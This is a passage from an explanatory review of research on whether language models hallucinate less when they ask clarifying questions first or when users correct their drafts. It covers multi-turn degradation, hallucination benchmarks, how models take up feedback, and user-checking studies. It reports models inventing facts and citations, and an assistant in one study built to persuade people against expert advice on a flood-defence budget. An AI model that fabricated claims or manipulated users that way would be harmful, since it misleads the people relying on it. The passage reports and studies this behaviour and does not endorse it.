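| Source of the clarifying question | Drew out the missing fact | F1 of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, one fact missing | – | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% | 55.2 |
| A program that repeated the trivia question | 32.8% | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on its own successful questions | 45.3% | 60.3 |
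| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 61.6 |
| A person | 68.5% | 68.8 |
| None, all facts supplied | – | 71.7 |

When a fact was missing, GPT-4o's clarifying questions recovered 46% of the lost performance, while a person's questions recovered 84%. Llama 3 did worse than a program that only repeated the trivia question, but it improved considerably after being trained on clarifying questions that had worked.

Some of GPT-4o's questions asked for information it already had. In one case, it had been given the fact that Roger Egeberg served in the Nixon administration, and it needed the dates of Nixon's presidency. It asked which president Egeberg had served under, while the person asked when Nixon was president. A model that made the same mistake with Joan Pettifer would ask where she works just after she had named her hospital, and would still lack the date she qualified.

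The comparison probably overstates how well people do, because the person was one of the researchers and knew how the task worked. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would have noticed that anything was missing, because the prompt told each model to ask a question. On the other hand, a real assistant could ask a second question if the first one failed, and current models may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

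The effect of a missing fact also depends on what the answering model learned in training. When Toles and colleagues used GPT-4o for the final step, deleting a fact lowered its score by 9 points, from 80.1 to 70.9, compared with 19 points for the small model. A model has not learned about Pettifer's career in training, so failing to ask her for a fact should matter more.

### Splitting one instruction into pieces

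Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model gets every fact, but over several messages, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces that together contain the same information.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025, first version) gives an example of a question split into five pieces. A boy called Jay is making snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four contain his opponent (his sister), how fast he works, how many snowballs he wants and how fast they melt. The right answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate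 will probably answer three.

A language model proposed the pieces and reworded them as remarks a user might make. The researchers dropped an instruction if giving all its pieces in one message led to a score below 80% of the original's, then checked the rest by hand.

The experiment had three main conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received the instruction split into pieces, as a bulleted list in one message. In the turn-by-turn condition, a simulated user began with the first piece and revealed at most one more in each later message. Comparing the concatenated condition with the full condition shows how much of any loss comes from rewording the instruction rather than from spreading it over several messages.

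The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, answers to primary-school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores were on average 39% lower in the turn-by-turn condition than with the full instruction. They were only about 5% lower in the concatenated condition, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

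| Task | Full | Concatenated | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Captions and summaries are the closest of these tasks to writing a biography from supplied facts, and GPT-4.1 lost about half its score on both. The caption score measures overlap with a reference text, so a true caption in different words loses points. The summary score measures how much the model included and how well it cited its sources. The lower scores therefore don't mean that the model made twice as many false statements.

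The summaries contain one direct sign of fabrication. Laban and Hayashi found that about 4% of citations in the first summaries of the turn-by-turn conversations pointed to documents the user had not yet supplied. They give no matching figure for summaries written from the full instruction, so it isn't clear whether splitting up the documents made such citations more common.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

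Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, so they could separate a model's good runs from its bad ones. They defined ability as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the score of a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

When the facts arrived turn by turn, ability fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The average gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction was about 50 points. The models could therefore often do the task from scattered facts, but they frequently failed to. Someone who wants one biography and runs the conversation only once may get a bad run.

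Making the models' word choices less random did not solve the problem. At the least random setting, the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was still around 30 points when they received information turn by turn, compared with under 10 when they received everything in one message. An early reply that differs by a word or two can change the rest of a conversation.

### How a planned interview differs

The turn-by-turn condition does not test asking first. The simulated user reveals another piece of the instruction each turn whether or not the model asks for it, although a question influences which piece comes next. Nobody tells the model that the instruction is incomplete. On four of the six tasks, the models usually attempted a complete answer in their first reply. Much of the experiment therefore measures the effect of answering too soon and carrying over errors from earlier drafts, which would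 not exist in a planned interview.

Some evidence suggests that waiting helps. On the coding and maths tasks, Laban and Hayashi grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. Scores averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since a model may answer early when it is hard to tell that something is missing. Scores rose by only about 1% when the models were warned that the user might reveal requirements gradually.

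Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, removed the drafts from finished turn-by-turn conversations. They kept the user's messages but replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", then had the model generate a new final answer. Its average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, closing roughly a seventh of the gap to its score with the full instruction.

This result counts against asking first, because it suggests that scattered facts cause trouble even without a draft. But the replacement also removed any questions the model had asked, and a user's "yes, per hour" is hard to interpret without the question before it. The effect also varied widely by task, with scores rising by 22 points on tool calls and falling by 13 on coding, where the earlier drafts were presumably useful. Neither version of the conversation matches a real interview, which would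 keep the questions and have no drafts.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) came closer by training five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to delay answering. In the first stage, each model learned from sample conversations to wait or ask for specific missing details, and to answer only when it had everything. This made the models too hesitant, so in the second stage each model learned to match, at the end of a conversation, the answer it would have given if it had received the same facts in one list.

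On maths problems, the trained models scored 92 to 100% as high over several turns as the original models did with a single message. Training closed 75 to 100% of the gap between single-message and multi-turn accuracy. A conversation therefore need not reduce accuracy much if the model has been trained to handle it. But the second stage of training taught the models more than to wait before answering, so asking alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ordinary users also can't retrain a model themselves.

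### Newer models

The loss persists in newer models, though it may be shrinking. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Li and colleagues ran all six tasks on five models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran four tasks on three models, leaving out captions and summaries. The table shows how many points out of 100 scores fell when models received the instruction turn by turn instead of in full. The figures for Liu, Zhu and colleagues are averages of their published task scores.

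| Model | Tested by | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Li and colleagues | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | Li and colleagues | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Li and colleagues | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Li and colleagues | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Liu and colleagues | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Liu and colleagues | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 42.6 |

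The two sets of figures are hard to compare. Models score low on captions and summaries even with a full instruction, which leaves less room for scores to fall, so including these tasks lowers the averages from Li and colleagues. The scoring also differed. Laban and colleagues scored each conversation on its best attempt, which favours the turn-by-turn condition, while Li and colleagues scored only the last answer.

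Within each study, a model's score with a complete prompt did not reliably predict its score in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4o mini when given the full instruction, but when the instruction came turn by turn, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 and GPT-4o mini scored 53.6. Of the models Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest with the full instruction, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell less in conversation.

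Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't fix this, because a user's fragmentary messages leave out information about what the user means. That is true in the middle of a conversation, but by the last turn the user has revealed every piece of the instruction, and models given the same pieces in one list score nearly as well as they do with the original instruction. The success of Chen and colleagues' training is also hard to reconcile with the argument.

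Liu and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that users typically expect a provisional answer immediately rather than a series of questions. Users may quit an interview halfway through, even if finishing it would improve the final text.

### Restating the facts in one prompt

If the trouble comes from facts scattered over a conversation, one remedy is to gather them into one prompt before the model writes. Laban and Hayashi tried two versions of this on the coding, database, tool-call and maths tasks. The user either repeated all the earlier facts in every message or restated everything once, at the end.

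| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Turn by turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Turn by turn, facts repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Turn by turn, facts restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the facts at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. Some of that gain may come from having another attempt, since the last message also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when the same list opened a new conversation. The earlier conversation seems to lower performance even when all the facts are restated.

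Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation. A user can first ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new conversation. Software could do the same after an interview. Once Pettifer had answered the questions, it could open a new conversation containing only her request and a list of her answers.

The way the software makes that list affects the results. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each turn-by-turn conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model had drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's from 60.8 to 81.9, still about 18 and 13 points below their scores with the full instruction. For GPT-4o mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, while the guided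 rewriting raised it to 73.9.

Under one of the printed rules, the rewriting model must take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies and speculative examples. This is a sensible precaution against hallucination. If the assistant had guessed that Pettifer studied at Bath, a careless summary could list Bath among her answers, and the next model could not distinguish it from what she actually said. Copying her answers word for word avoids this risk and is easy when the questions come from a fixed list.

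### Asking everything at once

In *First Ask Then Answer*, Fu and Du (2025) have the model ask all its questions in one message to avoid a long conversation. They prompt the model to act as an expert in the relevant field, ask for any missing key information and give examples to help the user answer. If nothing is missing, the model should answer directly. Otherwise, the user replies to all the questions together, and the model then answers.

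Even this exchange spreads the facts over two messages. When Laban and colleagues split instructions into only two pieces, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 to 49 points. But their model could answer after the first piece, whereas Fu and Du prompt the model to ask questions first.

Fu and Du wrote 300 incomplete requests covering twelve industries, such as "How to manage my diabetes?" For each request, a language model made up a detailed profile of the user. For the diabetes request, the relevant details included a blood-sugar reading, the current medication and a job that left little time for exercise. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered in three conditions. In the first, it received only the original request. In the second, it received an expert's version that included the profile's details and was meant to serve as a full prompt. In the third, it asked questions first,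 and a simulated user answered them from the profile.

Three other models graded the answers on nine qualities, including relevance, completeness, tone, and accuracy and safety. The table gives the overall scores, apparently out of 10.

| Grader | Bare prompt | Full prompt | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 5.95 | 8.37 | 8.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.71 | 8.32 | 8.56 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.01 | 8.41 | 8.86 |
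| Average | 6.22 | 8.37 | 8.66 |

According to Fu and Du's description of their experiment, o4-mini wrote all the answers and the three models in the table graded them. The differences between rows therefore show only how the graders differed. Fu and Du nevertheless discuss the results as if the three models had written the answers, and suggest that Claude responds best to the method.

Asking first beat the bare prompt by 39%, a large and believable gain. Its advantage over the full prompt was only 3.5%, and o3's scores showed no statistically significant difference. The two conditions may not have contained the same facts, so this result doesn't show that gathering facts through questions works better than putting the same facts in one message. The full prompt contained what its writer chose to include from the profile. The simulated user had to answer every question, and may have supplied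 details that the full prompt left out or made some up. Real users also skip questions and misunderstand them, as Fu and Du acknowledge.

The graders' combined rating for accuracy and safety averaged 6.6 with the bare prompt, 8.8 with asking first, and 8.6 with the full prompt. This rating is the closest the experiment comes to measuring hallucination, but it is only a rough measure, because an answer could score well for sound medical advice and still mention a symptom the user never reported. The bare prompt also had no instruction against inventing details, which may exaggerate the gain from asking first.

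### When each method works better

The choice depends on how many extra facts the questions bring out and how much accuracy the conversation costs. Let k be the share of the necessary facts that the user would include in a single prompt without help, and k′ the share the model has after asking. Let v be the number of points the model gains from having all the facts rather than none, and L the number it loses because they arrive in a conversation. If each fact contributes equally, asking first does better when:

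(k′ − k) · v > L

Suppose that having all the facts is worth 50 points, and that Pettifer would mention 40% of them unprompted and 80% after questions. The questions then add 20 points, so asking first is better with GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 13.7 points in turn-by-turn conversations, but worse with Qwen3-14B, which lost 22.4. If she would mention 70% unprompted, the questions add only 5 points, and a single prompt is better with either model. These shares are invented, and the loss in a planned interview is probably smaller than in a conversation where the model keeps answering too soon.

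Restating the answers in a new prompt changes the result. GPT-4o scored only about 2 points lower when given the instruction as a list of pieces than when given the original. If L is 2, asking first is better even when the questions add facts worth only 5 points. The formula leaves out the time the user spends answering.

Asking first therefore suits people who don't know what the task requires, such as Pettifer writing her first professional biography or a patient who doesn't realise that their medication matters. A complete prompt suits someone who already knows, such as a hospital administrator who writes staff biographies every month. The administrator could keep a list of the required facts, fill it in for each person and paste it into a new conversation, so the model wouldn't need to ask anything.

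## Asking first compared with correcting a draft

A user who doesn't want to answer questions or gather every fact in advance can let the model write a draft and then tell it what to fix. Mishra and Nouri claimed that asking first leaves less to correct, but they didn't test this. Bernadette Tix came closest to testing it, by building a program that wrote each document with and without questions and then let users revise both versions. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* gives the main results. Tix's doctoral dissertation, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (2024), also includes the users' comments.

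### A pilot with eight people

Tix and Binsted, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, first tried the program on eight people, who used it fourteen times. Each asked for a short document, such as an email or a letter. GPT-3.5 listed three things that were unclear or missing and turned each into a question. After the user answered, GPT-3.5 wrote one draft from the request and the answers, and another from the request alone.

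Users rated the two drafts almost equally on a scale of 1 to 5. The question-based drafts averaged 4.46 for closeness to what the user had hoped for, against 4.08 for the bare-prompt drafts. The averages were 3.77 and 3.69 for usefulness, and both were 4.31 for quality.

Users mainly complained that the question-based drafts stuck too closely to the information they had supplied, sometimes repeating their answers word for word. The bare-prompt drafts contained more new ideas, some of which users liked and others of which were false. A draft that only repeats the user's facts has little room for fabricated details, but the complaint suggests that users may prefer the less reliable draft.

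A document can repeat the user's facts and still be inconsistent. In a sample conversation Tix and Binsted invented for their paper, a teacher wants a lesson plan on Apollo 11 for a one-hour class. The plan gives the duration as one hour, but its activities add up to 65 minutes.

Users also saw little point in questions about simple facts, such as their organisation's name. The bare-prompt drafts often had marked blanks for these facts that users could fill in later.

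### The main study

Tix responded to both complaints by changing the prompts, telling the model to ask "insightful" questions and to include "creative original insights" in its writing without straying too far from what the user wanted. These changes suited a program meant to please its users, but they steered the questions away from facts the user knew and encouraged the model to add its own material. The main study is therefore a poor test of whether asking first stops the model from inventing facts.

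One user's comments suggest that the program missed useful information by avoiding simple questions. The user had typed into a feedback box that the letter came from the president of a chamber of commerce, but the model apparently never received this, and the question-based draft identified the writer as an industry representative. In another comment, the user suggested that the program ask for the writer's name and position.

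For each document, the program chose at random among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro. Users saw the two drafts side by side in random order and picked one. The study produced 71 usable comparisons from 65 people.

| | Question-based draft | Bare-prompt draft | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall, before revision | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful as it stood, before revision | 40 | 22 | 9 |
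| Preferred overall, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful as it stood, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Tix reported a p-value of 0.028 for the first row, meaning that a lead this large would rarely arise by chance if users had no preference. That figure fits a one-sided test, which considers only leads for the question-based draft. A two-sided test gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two drafts also differed in their prompts, not just in the answers. Only the prompt for the question-based draft asked for original insights, which may be why some users preferred it.

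The study measured preference and not factual accuracy. Nobody checked either draft for false statements, so 41 to 25 says nothing direct about hallucination.

### After revision

Users could then send up to three instructions for revising each draft. They revised at least one draft in 36 of the 71 cases, and their overall preference afterwards was 18 to 13 (p = 0.155).

This result does not show that revision removed the advantage of asking first, because the sample was too small to detect a preference of the original size. Among users with a preference, the share choosing the question-based draft fell only from 62% to 58%. Had it stayed at 62%, the split would have been about 19 to 12, and a one-sided test would still have given a p-value of 0.14. The drop was larger for usefulness, from 65% to 52%, so revision may well have narrowed that gap.

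The users who revised were also unrepresentative, since anyone happy with a draft had little reason to change it. None of the five people who had never used generative AI revised anything. Users 40 or over revised 2 of their 16 documents, while those under 30 revised 21 of 35. Regular users of AI, who presumably knew how to get what they wanted from a model, strongly preferred the bare-prompt draft after revising. The 18 to 13 split therefore comes from people for whom correcting a draft probably works better than average.

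Another feature of the design favoured correction. Everyone had answered the three questions before revising, so they could add the same information to the bare-prompt draft. Tix acknowledged this problem but found no way to avoid it. Someone correcting a draft outside the study has not seen the questions and may not think of those details.

The model seems to have mattered too. With GPT-4, users still preferred the question-based draft after revision, but with GPT-3.5 and Gemini the preference disappeared or reversed. Each model had only about a dozen of the 36 cases, so this is weak evidence.

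### Inventions that users noticed

The study's only evidence about invented content comes from users' comments. Tix found that users mentioned hallucinations more often when commenting on the bare-prompt drafts. One user's résumé included an invented weather-forecasting project, and another user said the internship descriptions in a cover letter were "entirely made up".

Two sets of comments, each apparently from one person, allow a direct comparison. In the first, the draft written from the bare prompt turned a monster-truck party into a costume party, which the user had never mentioned. The draft written after clarifying questions was better, but it assumed that the user had decorated the venue and had a monster-truck cake.

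In the second, a user liked one of the questions because they "hadn't even thought to include an update". The bare-prompt draft, which the model wrote without the answers, falsely stated that the user's health had improved. This is the study's clearest example of how asking first should work, because the question drew out a fact that the user would not have volunteered and that the model otherwise got wrong.

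The overall difference is small. Roughly six of the printed comments describe invented or false content in the bare-prompt drafts, compared with four in the question-based drafts. Comments were optional, and users would mostly have noticed errors about their own lives, so other errors could have gone unreported. For example, a memo one user requested on Canada and the law of the sea could have contained several false statements that the user had no way to spot.

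### When the model builds on a false draft

A false first draft may do harm beyond the errors it contains, because it becomes part of the model's input for the next message. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination over three-turn conversations in *HALLUHARD*. They prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions.

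In the three non-coding subjects, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. A checking program extracted individual claims, found the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, the citation details were wrong, or the source didn't fully support the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, its judgements of whether the sources supported the claims matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time. For coding, the program checked whole answers for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist.

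To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each non-coding subject. The table shows hallucination rates for two of the strongest models from late 2025.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
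| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, many of them about little-known papers, and counted a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Web search mainly reduced invented sources. On research papers, it cut Claude's faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported.

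In the three subjects with citations, the models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong references often reappeared. The share of wrong references from the first answer that reappeared later ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to about 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

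However, at least four-fifths of the wrong references did not reappear, so repetition explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones. The simulated user never pointed out an error, so the experiment shows what happens when nobody corrects the first answer.

In coding conversations, hallucination fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left less room for invention. This is plausible and suggests that the type of follow-up matters as much as the number of turns. Joan Pettifer's request to change one date would be more like the later coding questions than like an open-ended question about medical guidelines.

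*MT-Web2Code* (2026) isolates the effect of earlier errors in AI systems that edit web pages over several turns. The systems did about equally well on every turn when each edit started from a correct page, but quality fell substantially when each edit started from their own previous output. The study did not test biographies, but a false detail in a biography can spread in the same way. If a draft says Pettifer qualified in 2009, it may also credit her with seventeen years of experience, and correcting the date to 2006 could leave that number unchanged.

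### How fully models take up corrections

Jeripity Venkata found that models usually accept a plain factual correction, though less readily than a fact supplied before they answer. A vague correction is harder to use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five versions of Llama and Claude up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On competition mathematics, even the best models then stopped 15 to 25% short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On a set of difficult science questions, they stopped 3 to 8% short. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to an option they had already been told was wrong.

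Pettifer can avoid most of this difficulty by stating the right answer, such as "I qualified in 2006", so that the model has nothing to work out. If told only that "the part about my training is wrong", the model may replace one invented university with another. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises similar findings from earlier research, in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside help but could often fix an error once someone showed them where it was.

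Long conversations make correction less effective. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models solving logic puzzles kept over 90% of their correct entries from turn to turn, but became less responsive to new corrections as the conversation went on. The models did better when the researchers edited the wrong part of an answer and had the model continue from there. They also updated related entries that the researchers had not edited. A user can do something similar by editing the draft and pasting it into a new conversation.

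A model that makes a requested change may also damage the rest of the text. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. A simulated user read each report and asked for one missing piece of content, asked for a change of format, or told the agent to reflect and revise. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes on average, but across the three kinds of feedback, each agent removed or weakened between 16 and 28% of the content its first report had covered.

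The table shows the four agents that cite sources. The figures for supported claims are averages over three sets of questions, calculated from the published results.

| Agent | Added the missing content | Earlier content damaged in doing so | Cited claims supported, first report | After adding content | After a format change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 94% | 30% | 69% | 55% | 55% |
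| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 93% | 34% | 74% | 55% | 41% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93% | 39% | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| DR Tulu | 90% | 24% | 69% | 64% | 67% |

The last three columns are the most direct evidence that revising a draft can increase hallucination. A request to change the format gives an agent no reason to alter any facts, but the share of Perplexity's cited claims that their sources supported fell from 74% to 41% after such a request. DR Tulu's share fell by only two points, so a large drop is not inevitable. Neither better prompts nor a separate agent for revisions reliably solved the problem.

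A model can revise a one-page biography without unwanted changes much more easily than a long research report, and Pettifer's corrections would not require new searches. But there is a similar risk of changes elsewhere in the text whenever the model rewrites all of it, as Tix's program told it to do after every instruction. Pettifer would then have to reread the entire biography after changing one date. One of Tix's users, who wanted a Pokémon team, found that more specific instructions produced more false information and that the model could not fix its errors.

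The number of false claims left after a round of correction depends on how many the user notices as well as on the model:

false claims remaining = F(1 − q·a) + b

Here F is the number of false claims in the draft, q is the share the user notices, a is the share of those the model fixes when told, and b is the number of new false claims it adds while rewriting. In the earlier example, Pettifer's bare-prompt biography had 3.6 expected false claims, and answering five questions lowered this to 1.35. If she notices 70% of the errors and the model fixes 90% of those without adding any, correction leaves 1.33, about the same. If she notices only half, 1.98 remain. If she notices 70% but the rewriting adds half a false claim on average, 1.83 remain. The values of q, a and b are invented, but they show that correction can match asking first only if the user catches most of the errors.

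### What a draft makes visible

The best argument for starting with a draft is that it shows the user what information the text needs. Pettifer may not think to mention where she trained, and a model limited to three questions may not ask. But if the draft says that she studied at Bath, she will see that a biography includes a university and that this one is wrong. She can then correct only the sentences that are wrong, provided she notices them all.

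Correction can also take less effort. Sessions in Tix and Binsted's pilot, including the survey, averaged almost 17 minutes and ranged from 6 to 42, mostly because some people wrote much longer answers. A user whose draft is nearly right can fix it in less time than the average session. But one user in the main study said that revising drafts from ordinary chatbots usually took a lot longer than answering the questions. In the exit survey, 55 of the 65 users said they would answer questions if it led to better results.

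A draft with marked blanks has some of the advantages of both methods, since the user can see what is missing and the model doesn't invent it. The user can then fill in the blanks by hand, so the model can't change anything else. Models sometimes leave blanks without being told to, as GPT-3.5 did in the pilot.

A draft with blanks for missing details can still contain invented ones, though. Tix asked OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, for a cover letter for a job as an assistant professor, and gave no other information. The letter had blanks for the applicant's name, university, research topic and dissertation title. But it also stated that the applicant had recently completed a doctorate, had published the research, and had "consistently received positive feedback from students". An applicant could fill in every blank and still send a letter with three claims they had never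 made.

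## How users check an answer after being asked questions

A false statement does less harm if the user catches it. Clarifying questions could make users less likely to do so, because someone who has just told the model what they want may read its answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies.

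### The smart-lock task

Each participant worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. A brief listed three requirements, and a chat assistant then recommended a plan. Half of the participants saw the plan immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

In one scenario, the user is buying a smart lock that must have a keypad, be installed within a week, and let a neighbour in on eleven consecutive days to look after a cat. The brief doesn't specify some preferences, such as whether the user would rather install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant could ask about this, but neither answer changes the one-week deadline.

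Zheng and colleagues assembled replies of about 200 words from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, with one paragraph for each requirement. For example, a participant who chose to fit the lock received a paragraph about fitting it. The installation could be finished within five days in the correct version, but in the faulty version the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive, which broke the deadline.

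Every participant received one correct reply and two that each contained one error. For participants who had answered questions, one error was about a topic the assistant had asked about, and the other was about the topic it hadn't. Both replies with errors still followed the preferences the participant had given.

The brief stayed on the screen, so participants could find any fault by comparing the reply with it. They then accepted the whole reply or chose paragraphs and wrote a request to change them. Their instructions were to check replies against the requirements, with no mention of errors.

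### What participants accepted

| Measure | No questions | After two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty replies where the request named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty replies where the participant later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
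| Replies for which the participant opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

Participants who had answered questions spent less time on the replies and accepted more of them, both correct and faulty. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any reply, but not worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 24 points with questions and 22 without.

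Participants who answered questions accepted more faulty replies, and most of the increase came from faults in matters the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a fault in one of those matters and 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere, which is close to the 39% accepted by people who answered no questions. In their requests, participants named 23% of the faults in matters the assistant had asked about and 37% of the others. For example, someone who had just said they would fit the lock was apparently less likely to check when the bracket would arrive.

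The three non-significant differences all point towards less checking, and a larger sample might confirm them. The experiment shows that people spent less time and accepted more, but it does not show that they found fewer faults overall. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly either.

Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later reported noticing the fault. They reported noticing it only after the researchers had explained it, so some may have overstated what they noticed.

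### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues' main explanation is that asking and answering a question can make a matter feel settled. In conversation, people ask questions to establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, and users in Tix's study enjoyed being asked questions too. General trust did not clearly change, which fits this explanation because people may have felt that the assistant had dealt with this task without thinking it more reliable in general.

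But replies to people who answered questions also matched their preferences better. Two of the three paragraphs followed the participant's own choices, whereas a program made those choices at random for people who answered no questions. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves but was offered a paid installer had a reason to reject the reply even if they had missed the fault. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of replies without questions to 11% with them, so some of the increase in acceptance is the intended benefit of asking.

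The same problem affects the comparison within the group that answered questions, because the paragraph on the remaining matter also followed a random preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations. A third group could help. Its members would state their preferences in a full prompt and receive equally well-matched replies. If they checked those replies as little as the people who answered questions did, asking first would be no riskier than a full prompt.

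Familiarity may also explain part of the drop in reading time, since participants had already thought about the options, but it doesn't explain as well why they accepted more faults in those matters. Participants also received the same payment however long they took, so those who had already spent time answering questions may have wanted to finish.

Research on other systems gives some support to the idea that people judge whether a system understands them by how the conversation goes. *PAIR* (2026) describes an agent that estimates users' emotions and offers support. Fourteen participants valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, and their ratings of how well they felt understood averaged 5.45 out of 7 across sessions. These ratings had little relation to the errors in the agent's numerical estimates. Participants never saw those estimates, so they could hardly have taken them into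 account, and they could feel understood by an agent that had misjudged them.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no detectable effect of personal framing on reliance. An assistant tried to persuade 407 people to go against experts' advice on a flood-defence budget. For some of them, it explained its arguments using their job, studies or hobbies. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, whether or not the assistant used this framing. This is only weak evidence against the idea that personalisation caused Zheng and colleagues' result, because the framing changed only the explanations, whereas in the smart-lock task the assistant recommended what the participant had chosen.

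*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask for context. The 130 participants, who asked about their own health, found the version that asked for context more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, one person said that being asked made him "a little more confident". The researchers planted no errors and did not test whether people checked the answers, so his confidence may have been justified.

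### False facts may be harder to catch

The plan in the smart-lock experiment was wrong only because it broke a requirement in the brief. Every paragraph, including the one about the bracket, matched its sources, so the faults were not hallucinations.

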